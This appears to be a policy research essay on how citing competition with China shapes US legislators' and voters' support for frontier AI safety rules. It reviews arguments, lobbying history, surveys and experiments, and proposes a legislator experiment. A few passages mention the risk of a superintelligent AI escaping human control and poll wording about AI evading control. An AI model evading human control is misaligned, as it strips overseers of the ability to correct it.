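# How Invoking a Foreign Rival Changes Legislators' Willingness to Impose AI Safety Rules

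## The argument, its premises and how its influence can be judged

Rival-state framing means presenting a policy choice mainly as a move in a contest with another country. In debates over rules for artificial intelligence (AI), that country is usually China. For example, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters on 15 September 2026 that Congress could not impose a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China". According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he added that AI companies could regulate themselves and did not need the government to tell them to slow down.

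Johnson's remark is a blocking use of the frame, meaning that it cites the rival as a reason to reject, weaken or delay a safety requirement. Legislators also make supporting use of the frame, citing the same rival as a reason to adopt a safety or security requirement. A safety requirement is a legal duty on AI developers to test, report, secure, audit or withhold a model because of the harm it could do. Most of the duties in dispute concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them or by the size of the developer. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. An export control is a legal limit on selling a technology, or giving access to it, abroad. The export controls discussed here mainly cover AI chips.

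How much Johnson meant to rule out is less clear than the quotation suggests. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, reported a broader version from a CNN interview two days earlier, in which Johnson warned that China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, reported that he urged Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium", which is a much narrower target. On 15 September he also told reporters that AI needed independent auditors and transparency from developers. A moratorium would delay a company by a very different amount of time than an audit requirement would, so an argument that succeeds against the first may not work against the second.

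### The four premises

For Johnson's argument to count against a given rule, four things have to be true:

- The rule slows domestic developers.
- The rival's developers face no comparable delay.
- The lead is small enough for the delay to matter.
- Losing the lead is worse than the risk the rule addresses.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) tests a list similar to this one. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off oversight until it has an unassailable lead, and argues that the belief fails by its own standard of national security. The article is a polemic as well as a survey, and its evidence is stronger for some premises than for others.

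Abiri's argument is weakest on the cost of regulation. Opponents say that compliance diverts money from research, approval takes months, and founders and investors will leave for a looser jurisdiction. Abiri answers mostly with cases from outside frontier AI. Britain's financial regulator ran a "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme for new products, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. IBM reported that common standards for tracing data cut its clearance time for third-party data by 58 per cent. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

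These cases support the modest claim that a rule's cost depends largely on its design. They don't show how much a duty to test or audit a frontier model would cost. The sandbox loosened an existing approval process, IBM was describing its own data programme, and the drug regulator, however quick, still keeps a product off the market until it finishes its review. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, on whose work Abiri draws, offers more direct evidence about Europe. Bradford attributes the EU's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets, but accepts that digital regulation imposes real costs, especially on smaller firms.

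The belief that China leaves its own developers free is easier to check, and in its simple form it is wrong. In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, praised the repeal of President Biden's AI order, which in his view had hamstrung American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same. "Obviously not," he added. But China had introduced binding rules for generative AI in July 2023. These Interim Measures require security assessments, algorithm filings and adherence to "core socialist values". Abiri, citing the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives the example of Baidu, whose chatbot ERNIE Bot waited roughly six months for regulators to complete their assessment.

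The premise holds up better as the narrower claim that China's AI rules are lenient and aimed largely at content and political control. Beijing softened the 2023 rules before issuing them, dropping a blanket licensing requirement, and applied them only to products for the public. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese regulation, argues that this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. And because of the rules' focus, a Chinese developer that complies with them may not have tested its model for catastrophic misuse or loss of control, the risks that many American safety bills address.

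How small the American lead is depends on the measure. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025, according to Stanford figures that Abiri reports. The gap in resources was far wider. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. The analyst Chris McGuire, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, considers the most important variable to be total computing power, which depends on the number and quality of the chips each side can make.

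Both measures give less support than one might expect for using the argument to block safety rules. If computing power decides the contest, the American lead is large and a few weeks of testing would not erase it. If model scores decide it, a delay could change who is ahead, but a lead that shrinks by four fifths in thirteen months is a poor reason to give up oversight. The argument is strongest if even a brief lead at the right moment brings a permanent advantage. Some forecasters expect this from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems until one country's models far surpass human ability.

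The claim that falling behind is worse than the risk also depends mostly on that special case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would improve safety, because the leader could "cash in" part of it to do extra work on controlling its systems at the critical time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt nearly every step of this argument. It depends on China not launching a preventive war, on Washington then being able to impose a safety regime on Beijing or disarm it without unacceptable losses, and on the winning government caring enough about safety to slow down. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. And if the first superintelligent system escaped human control, both countries would lose, whichever had built it.

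No measurement can settle that comparison, because it depends on probabilities that experts estimate very differently. A legislator who thinks the risk of catastrophe is negligible will accept competition with China as a reason to block safety rules even when hardly any lead is at stake, while one who thinks catastrophe is likely will reject that reason even if the lead is real. Johnson belongs in the first group. At the same press conference, he said the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His low estimate of the danger may account for much of the influence that the China argument appears to have on him.

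### The rival as a reason to regulate

A legislator can accept that the lead over China is valuable and see that as a reason to impose safety rules rather than relax them. If a frontier model is a strategic asset, a rival gains by stealing it, and a lead gained through lighter rules disappears once a thief has copied the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make it work. Intruders stole details of OpenAI's internal AI work in 2023. On this reasoning, a duty to secure models protects the lead, which justifies the cost of compliance.

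The same document can invoke a foreign rival both to support AI safety rules and to oppose regulation. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, the AI developer Anthropic pointed to China's advances and called for federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system rapidly. Abiri notes that Anthropic also urged the government, in the same submission, to find and remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment.

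Another argument for regulation concerns who writes the world's AI rules. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched a framework for AI legislation with a speech, cited by Abiri, warning that Beijing might overtake the United States and decide how the world governs AI. This implies that the United States should have rules of its own to offer. But people who want fewer rules can use the same argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. He wrote this as conservatives were attacking Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation. An observer can therefore learn little from an appeal to global standards until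 the speaker says what the standard would require.

Another argument appeals to a shared danger. Rendall and colleagues hold that China and the United States both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, and that joint research on safety might succeed even where treaties fail. This fits the idea of rival-state framing only loosely, because it presents the other country partly as a fellow potential victim. But they also deny that one side's restraint is simply the other side's gain, which directly counters the use of a rival to block safety rules. Johnson himself saw some room for cooperation. He expected Presidents Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another" on AI when they met later that month, though he rejected any transnational agency to regulate it.

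Chip export controls are the restriction for which members of Congress have most broadly invoked a foreign rival. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* shows that Republicans and Democrats have both cited the race to argue for tighter controls.

### Origins, 2016 to 2021

The argument predates ChatGPT by about six years. In the autumn of 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce subcommittee overseeing AI, opened a hearing by warning that "ceding leadership" in the technology to China, Russia and other governments could have grave results for national security. The next year China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed at once. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race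 in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*.

Companies soon used the comparison to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate in April 2018 after Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He argued that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. A news photographer captured his notes, which included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, traced the same reasoning through later fights over privacy and antitrust law. In September 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper warning of the national-security dangers of the House antitrust bills. Twelve former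 security officials followed with a similar letter, and *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the idea official standing. In its final report, in 2021, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The commission closed that October, and Schmidt continued its work at the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project.

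The early history matters for judging the later cases because opponents of regulation were already invoking foreign rivals against rules on privacy and market power, when few people were proposing safety requirements for frontier models. The argument did not always succeed. President Biden rejected it outright in his July 2021 order on competition, declaring that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. China was at that time tightening antitrust enforcement against its own national champions, Alibaba and Tencent.

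### Did industry build the race?

*When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim on technology companies as power brokers, makes the fullest case that the China argument had influence. Liu's article for Transformer draws on the same research. It traces the claim of an AI race with China from Zuckerberg's testimony to OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House, which mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal, from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules. It also cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington to Liu: "attach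 the word China to anything and you can get it done".

The stronger part of the thesis is about China itself. In an earlier paper, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one, because a race needs two competitors trying to win. On this account, the actual race is mainly between American companies. Liu adds that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive statement of AI strategy, does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would require.

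Several facts count against the claim that industry invented the contest. Cruz gave his warning in 2016, before China's plan and Zuckerberg's testimony. Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies, with Anthropic supporting tighter chip controls and Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposing them. Some of the pressure came from organisations with no product to sell. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), financed two think tanks that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's policy of containing China.

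Chinese leaders do talk about AI as a contest. Abiri, who is critical of the race narrative, quotes Xi Jinping in 2018 ordering his country to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and argues that Beijing also loosens rules for the sake of speed, though more narrowly. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who now works on drafting AI legislation, told Roll Call that "the competition itself is real" but that people use it to unlock policies, including preemption, that should be judged on their own merits. Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for information policy, went further and called American leadership in AI essential to the country's strategic interests.

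The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. There is good evidence that the United States and China compete over AI, commercially and militarily. The evidence that both are racing to build superintelligence, with lasting dominance for the winner, is much weaker for China. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 publications and found a similar split, including a smaller group of writers who accept some of the security concerns but still criticise the narrative built on them. It explains the narrative's appeal through "securitisation", in which people who accept that an issue is a threat from another state will also accept exceptional measures they would otherwise refuse. People who invoke the rivalry to block AI safety rules often cite evidence of ordinary competition as if it showed the urgency of a winner-takes-all race.

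Abiri says that the story leads to deregulation, and calls the link between AI leadership and national security a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation. The evidence is mainly that officials and companies used the argument and decisions then went their way. This doesn't show that the decisions would have been different if nobody had mentioned China.

### How a frame could change an outcome

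The argument can influence legislators most directly by changing what they believe. A legislator hears that a rule would help China, comes to see the rule as more harmful, and votes against it. Psychologists and political scientists call this a framing effect, which is a change in opinion or behaviour caused by how someone describes a choice when the choice itself stays the same. Researchers can test for it by randomly varying the description, as they have done with state legislators.

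Invoking a foreign rival can also matter without changing anyone's mind. A legislator who already opposes a rule out of party loyalty, distrust of regulators or closeness to the industry may find it easier to vote no when there is a patriotic reason to give. That cover still affects outcomes if the legislator would have hesitated to block the rule for the other reasons alone.

Invoking a rival can also shape the agenda. In May 2025 Cruz, by then chairman of the full Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". That framing makes witnesses on chips, power supply and permits the natural choice, and puts anyone who has come to talk about testing on the defensive. Repetition may weaken the effect. At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, said that talk of beating China had become commonplace and worried that it was being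 used in place of a strategy.

Finally, a bill about national security may go to a different committee from a bill about consumer protection, one whose members have different expertise, industry allies and habits of secrecy. The agencies that bills put in charge can differ in the same ways. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of a bill on frontier developers, defended its choice of the Commerce Department by saying that the work there would be visible to the public "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". A change of committee or agency can weaken or strengthen a safety requirement, depending on which one takes over.

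### Tests of influence

Each of these routes leaves different traces, and five questions help to find them in a given bill or vote.

If a decision-maker's speech or veto message never mentions the rival, that counts against the idea that the rival gave public cover. A mention proves less, because politicians choose reasons that sound good. In September 2026, Johnson cited China, said companies could police themselves, and said the danger was exaggerated. Any one of these reasons would have been enough for him to oppose a moratorium.

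*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses linked unfettered development to American values and that a number of senators then made the same link. The witnesses may have persuaded the senators, but it is equally plausible that the senators welcomed a view they already held. Only the senators' earlier statements can distinguish the two explanations. Cruz's 2016 hearing shows that he held his view before 2023.

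A legislator who supported a safety requirement but opposed it after hearing the argument about China is far better evidence of the argument's influence than any number of lifelong opponents of such rules who cite the argument. If a vote splits along party lines and no one has changed position, party is the simpler explanation.

Legislators' amendments are evidence of what concerned them. Legislators who feared delay should have shortened deadlines, dropped approval steps or made duties depend on what other countries do, while those who feared theft should have added security provisions. An amendment that changes only the fines, or which court hears a case, points to some other concern.

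Finally, many other factors could explain the result in September 2026. President Trump had called the alarm over AI a "hoax". Senator John Barrasso, the Republican whip, blamed a short calendar and other priorities. Cruz wondered whether the parties could agree, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed letting a weak federal standard preempt state laws. Roll Call found no safety bill with a critical mass of support. All of these obstacles would have existed even if Johnson had not mentioned China.

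## What experiments and surveys show about legislators and voters

No one can observe how a vote would have gone if China had never come up, but experiments that randomly assign messages offer a partial substitute. At least one experiment has tested a message about competition with China on American state legislators, though it measured only whether they wanted to know more.

### Getting legislators' attention

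In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists working with a non-partisan AI think tank, emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, background on the think tank. Each type had two versions, one emphasising technological competition and the other the ethics of AI. The competition story was about the growing competition between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers counted clicks on the links, as well as registrations and attendance at a webinar they held for legislators that December.

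Offices that received a story engaged 34 per cent more than the control group, and offices that received expert information engaged 28 per cent more, according to the published paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023). These increases are relative, so if 10 per cent of the control group had responded, 13.4 per cent of the story group would have. The competition and ethics frames were equally effective, regardless of the legislator's party.

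In state legislatures in 2021, the subject of China attracted no more interest than the ethics of AI did. That result is hard to reconcile with a China specialist's claim to Transformer that mentioning China can get anything done in Washington.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about votes. Someone who clicks on a story about China may agree with it, disagree with it or just be curious. The emails offered information without asking for a decision, and none presented a trade-off between competing with China and adopting a safety rule. A legislator could find both subjects equally interesting and still give one far more weight when they conflict. The experiment's age also matters, because offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, which suggests that novelty was part of the appeal. A legislator who was new to the subject in 2021 has probably heard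 the China argument many times since.

### What state and local officials say they want

The research team followed the experiment with a survey, reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). They invited 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators, and nobody replied from California or Texas. Respondents probably also cared more about AI than the 98 per cent who did not reply.

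One question, close to the choice that legislators face over safety rules, asked them whether keeping the United States ahead of the world in AI was more urgent than making AI respect human rights and ethical values. The article doesn't report how many legislators chose each answer. The researchers used the responses only in a statistical analysis of 12 questions, which covered the 91 legislators who had answered them all. Answers varied mainly along one line, with innovation at one end and ethics, regulation and careful management at the other. A legislator's position on that line had little to do with party.

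The most relevant question with published percentages did not mention other countries. It asked legislators to choose between the view that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its risks manageable, and the view that its social and ethical risks are a major concern. Seventy-three per cent chose the second view, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans. Almost two thirds of legislators wanted to start regulating immediately.

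Democrats and Republicans agreed less when Jacobson and colleagues asked about methods. While 67 per cent of Democrats favoured formal regulation, only 38 per cent of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred the government to monitor companies and offer incentives. The question didn't mention China, so the parties' older disagreement about regulation may be enough to explain a later split over an AI bill.

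The article also describes a bill that passed after both its sponsor's argument and its contents changed. In 2019 an Idaho Republican proposed rules for the algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. When colleagues disputed his side's claims about racial bias, he argued for transparency instead. Legislators also removed the requirement to show that the algorithms were free of bias, and the weaker bill passed unanimously. The new argument may have won votes, but its effect can't be separated from the effect of weakening the bill. A framing effect requires the choice itself to stay the same, and in a working legislature the bill often changes along with the argument.

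Officials' views on regulation can change quickly. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the researchers consider it a likely cause, though they can't rule out others.

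These officials have little power over frontier models, and 57 per cent of them thought their own governments were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. The 25-point rise among Republicans in one year suggests that many had no settled opinion. A message about China could plausibly influence such officials, but so could the next big AI news story. When Hatz and colleagues asked how AI would affect international conflict, about a quarter answered "don't know", one of the highest rates in the survey.

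### How members of Congress talked about AI

Before ChatGPT, only a minority of posts about AI by members of Congress mentioned foreign competition. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 1,477 of their tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019. About 28 per cent mentioned innovation, 28 per cent ethics, and 13 per cent competition with other countries. By contrast, over two thirds of *New York Times* articles about AI mentioned competition.

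Schiff also tested whether the public was leading Congress, by checking whether changes in what people posted predicted what members posted afterwards. Public attention to AI in general, or to its economic side, predicted congressional attention, but public attention to ethics did not. Schiff warns that this method can only hint at causes. Tweets are also weak evidence of how members would vote.

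How often people use a frame is also a poor guide to how much it matters. In an earlier dissertation that drew on federal policy documents as well as social media, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), Schiff found that social and ethical questions got plenty of attention, but much of it was superficial, and policymakers partly absorbed those questions into their concerns about innovation and geopolitical competition. This suggests that a politician can talk about ethics as often as about China and still consider it less important.

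### Two tests of the China message on voters

Legislators also respond to what they think voters will punish, so it matters whether the argument works on the public. The earliest experiment, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, comes from a 2019 report by the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. All the respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article, which took one of three forms:

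- A senior National Security Council official argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The article gave the same warning about war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other called for cooperation with China, for example on common safety standards, even if the United States gave up some advantages. The official's call to stay ahead had little effect on either rating. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent.

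The experiment does not establish that the China argument is ineffective. Everyone, including the control group, had just read about an arms race with China, so the official's message may have added very little. Respondents were also judging military spending, which differs from a duty to test or audit a commercial model. Many saw no conflict between the two policies. The correlation between the two answers was only -0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other.

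A poll from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling organisation, suggests the opposite. At first, 66 per cent of the Americans polled preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, while 19 per cent preferred policies that allow it. When the same people answered again after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50 per cent and support for rapid development rose to 33 per cent. The published summary is undated, but it must be later than the White House's 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which it discusses.

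This poll is the most direct evidence that invoking China to oppose AI rules can change public opinion, but it had no control group. People who see the same question twice may guess what the pollster is hoping for, which would exaggerate the effect, or repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide some of it. Respondents also heard only one side. In a real debate, someone would reply that an unsafe or easily stolen model also helps China. Even with these advantages for the message, clearly more respondents still favored limits after hearing it, and America's New Majority Project acknowledges that rapid development is still a minority position.

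Some voters who accept the argument respond by supporting an international agreement. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which liberals and conservatives reacted to messages about AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and that most of those men then supported a binding international agreement. However, 74 per cent of respondents to the conservative poll did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with one. Focus groups are too small to measure how common these views are, and Engagious was looking for an effective case for safety rules.

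### Support for leadership when it costs nothing

When polls ask only whether American leadership in AI matters, respondents tend to say it does. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey that asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three per cent said "extremely" or "very" important, 34 per cent said "somewhat", and 22 per cent said "not too" or "not at all". Answers differed by party and even more by age. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners chose "extremely" or "very" important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. So did 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

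In spring 2025, RAND, a research organisation, asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). It paid for the survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 per cent gave it a 10 and 72 per cent gave it at least a 6. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win.

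The two surveys' results are closer than their headlines suggest. Pew could have reported 77 per cent if it had included people who answered "somewhat important". But neither survey measured what people would give up for leadership, so a legislator can't use either one to show that voters would accept weaker safety rules in return.

RAND found that people who knew more about AI valued American leadership in AI more but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. It infers that the worry comes from broader attitudes towards China. If so, mentioning China in an AI debate may provoke much the same reaction as mentioning it in a debate about ports or farmland. Politicians who warn about losing the lead assume a lead that few Americans think exists. Pew Research Center found that only 12 per cent of Americans thought the United States was ahead in AI, while 36 per cent thought China was and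 the rest called it even or were unsure.

### Making voters choose

Other pollsters put safety and competitiveness in the same question. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research from 3 to 7 April. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even when told it might cede the American lead to China. Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

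A year earlier, the company asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities in every party supported them. Most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Swartz concludes that people want both safety and an American lead, but choose safety when they have to pick.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours safety regulation, found even larger majorities. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June through opt-in online panels. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8. The survey described the standards as keeping AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the alternative left users responsible for anything illegal. It's hard to imagine many voters choosing the alternative when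 the options are described this way.

In the same survey, support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative. When voters had to choose between a ban and allowing data centres with no AI rules, 57 per cent wanted the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight questions.

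The lowest of those figures came from a question that used a national-security argument for testing, which 65 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats favoured. Mandatory safety testing before release, without the security label, drew 72 per cent from both parties. The security version was therefore less popular even among Republicans, whom supporters of safety rules often expect security language to win over. AI Policy Institute did not assign the wordings at random, and the questions differed in other ways, so the comparison is at most weak evidence that security language lowers support. Export controls on AI, which are aimed at foreign adversaries, had the widest party gap in the survey, with 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats in favour.

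Sponsors tend to publish results that suit them. The AI Policy Institute reports that only 16 per cent of voters would bar states from regulating AI. The Cicero Institute, which is wary of state rules, cited its own poll in *Keeping America at the Forefront of AI Innovation* as proof that voters don't want "patchwork state regulations". Both findings could be accurate, since a voter may dislike a patchwork and still want the states to act while Congress does nothing. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work AI threatens. In that poll, guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology.

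### Seven countries, with no rival in the question

Varying several features of a policy at once can reduce the influence of a single loaded question. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals that differed at random in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

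Proposals aimed at safety had a 12-point advantage over those aimed at innovation, equivalent to winning about 56 per cent of the time instead of 44. This effect was roughly four times as large as that of either other feature. It was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and too weak in China to distinguish from chance. Left-right ideology made no difference.

The experiment never named a foreign rival, so it gives a baseline for opinion without the China argument. National competition may still have influenced the results. Respondents in most countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international governance because of their countries' competitive positions.

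Their most useful finding about legislators is indirect. People who combined high education, high income and a professional or managerial job still favoured safety over innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. Many legislators fit that description. If they share the preferences of people like them, they would favour safety rules somewhat less than their voters do, even if nobody mentioned China. A researcher who attributed the whole difference between politicians and the public to the China argument would then overstate its influence.

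### What a legislator could learn from one poll

Suppose a member of Congress is considering a bill requiring outside audits of frontier models, and a colleague warns that voters will punish anyone who lets China take the lead in AI. The member looks up the Change Research survey from April 2026.

The survey gives the member a reason to doubt the warning. Most voters chose stricter rules after reading that the country might lose its lead, which does not fit the claim that the public as a whole puts beating China first. Among Republicans, more favoured regulation than opposed it. A simple random sample of the survey's size, 2,702 respondents, would have a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, so a comfortable majority would be unlikely to come from chance.

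The member still can't tell how much the mention of China changed people's minds. Measuring that would require asking a comparable group the same question without mentioning China. Suppose 70 per cent of that group wanted stricter rules, compared with 55 per cent of the group that read about China. Mentioning China would then have reduced support by 15 points, though a majority would still want stricter rules. If the figures were 56 and 55 per cent, it would have had almost no effect. In both cases, the headline would be that a majority prefers safety.

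The survey also provides little information about the member's own voters. Its 2,702 respondents average about six for each of the 435 House districts. Its question was about stricter regulation in general, and someone who wants that may not want audits.

Some respondents may have rejected the trade-off itself. A voter who thinks that audits would barely slow anyone down, or that China is already ahead, can choose stricter rules without agreeing to sacrifice American leadership for safety. A convincing argument that the rules would set the United States back might change that voter's answer.

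Finally, choosing an option in a survey is easier than changing a vote. The Change Research question asked respondents to weigh safety against the possible loss of the lead. An opponent's advertisement would present the loss as certain and leave safety out. A legislator would need to know how many people would vote differently after seeing the ad, which a poll about policy preferences can't measure.

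### An experiment that would test the effect on legislators

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned legislators to hear the China argument against a safety rule and compared their decisions. The nearest work is in South Korea. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2025 conference paper, with C. H. Chung and M. H. Kim, on a conjoint experiment about AI governance in the National Assembly. A 2026 conference paper, *Elite-Public Perceptual Dynamics on AI Governance*, compares legislative experts with ordinary citizens. No foreign rival is mentioned in either paper's title or in the short summary of the 2026 paper.

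Researchers can run experiments on real bills. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive research about pending proposals. In the Niskanen Center interview *policymakers follow informed expertise*, he described meeting about 75 legislators in a Southern state and briefing each on four bills chosen at random from a set of 16. The legislators who weren't briefed on a given bill served as the comparison group for that bill.

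A test of the China argument could use the same approach with a pending bill on frontier models. Every legislator would read an identical summary of the bill, followed by one of five versions of the debate:

| Version | Argument after the summary |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Delay | Audits will slow American developers by several months |
| Delay and China | Audits will slow American developers by several months, and Chinese developers will catch up |
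| Theft | The bill's security rules will stop criminals from stealing models |
| Theft and China | The bill's security rules will stop Chinese intelligence from stealing models |

The important comparisons are between the versions with and without China. Politicians who warn about China usually also claim that a rule will be slow and expensive, which a legislator may dislike no matter who benefits. Subtracting the result for "delay" from the result for "delay and China" isolates what mentioning China adds to the case against the bill. Comparing the two theft versions in the same way isolates what it adds to the case for the bill.

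The experiment should also test whether the China argument changes legislators' beliefs or gives them political cover. Researchers could promise half the legislators anonymity and tell the other half that their names would appear with their published answers. If the argument reduced support equally in both groups, it probably changed what legislators thought of the bill. If it reduced support only among those answering publicly, it more likely gave them a respectable reason for a position they already preferred. Researchers could also ask which amendments legislators wanted, as a further check on what worried them, and then track who co-sponsored the bill and how each legislator voted.

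Recruiting enough legislators would be the main difficulty. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 10-point difference between two versions, the experiment would need about 390 people in each. Five versions would need almost 2,000 legislators, or 27 per cent of those Jacobson and colleagues invited. Detecting an effect as large as the 16-point fall in the conservative poll would take about 765 across all five versions. With only 129 respondents, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 39 points or more, and comparing public with anonymous answers would take still more people. Emails alone would probably not recruit enough legislators. In-person briefings through an organisation that legislators already trust would have a better chance, and asking each legislator about several bills would reduce the number needed.

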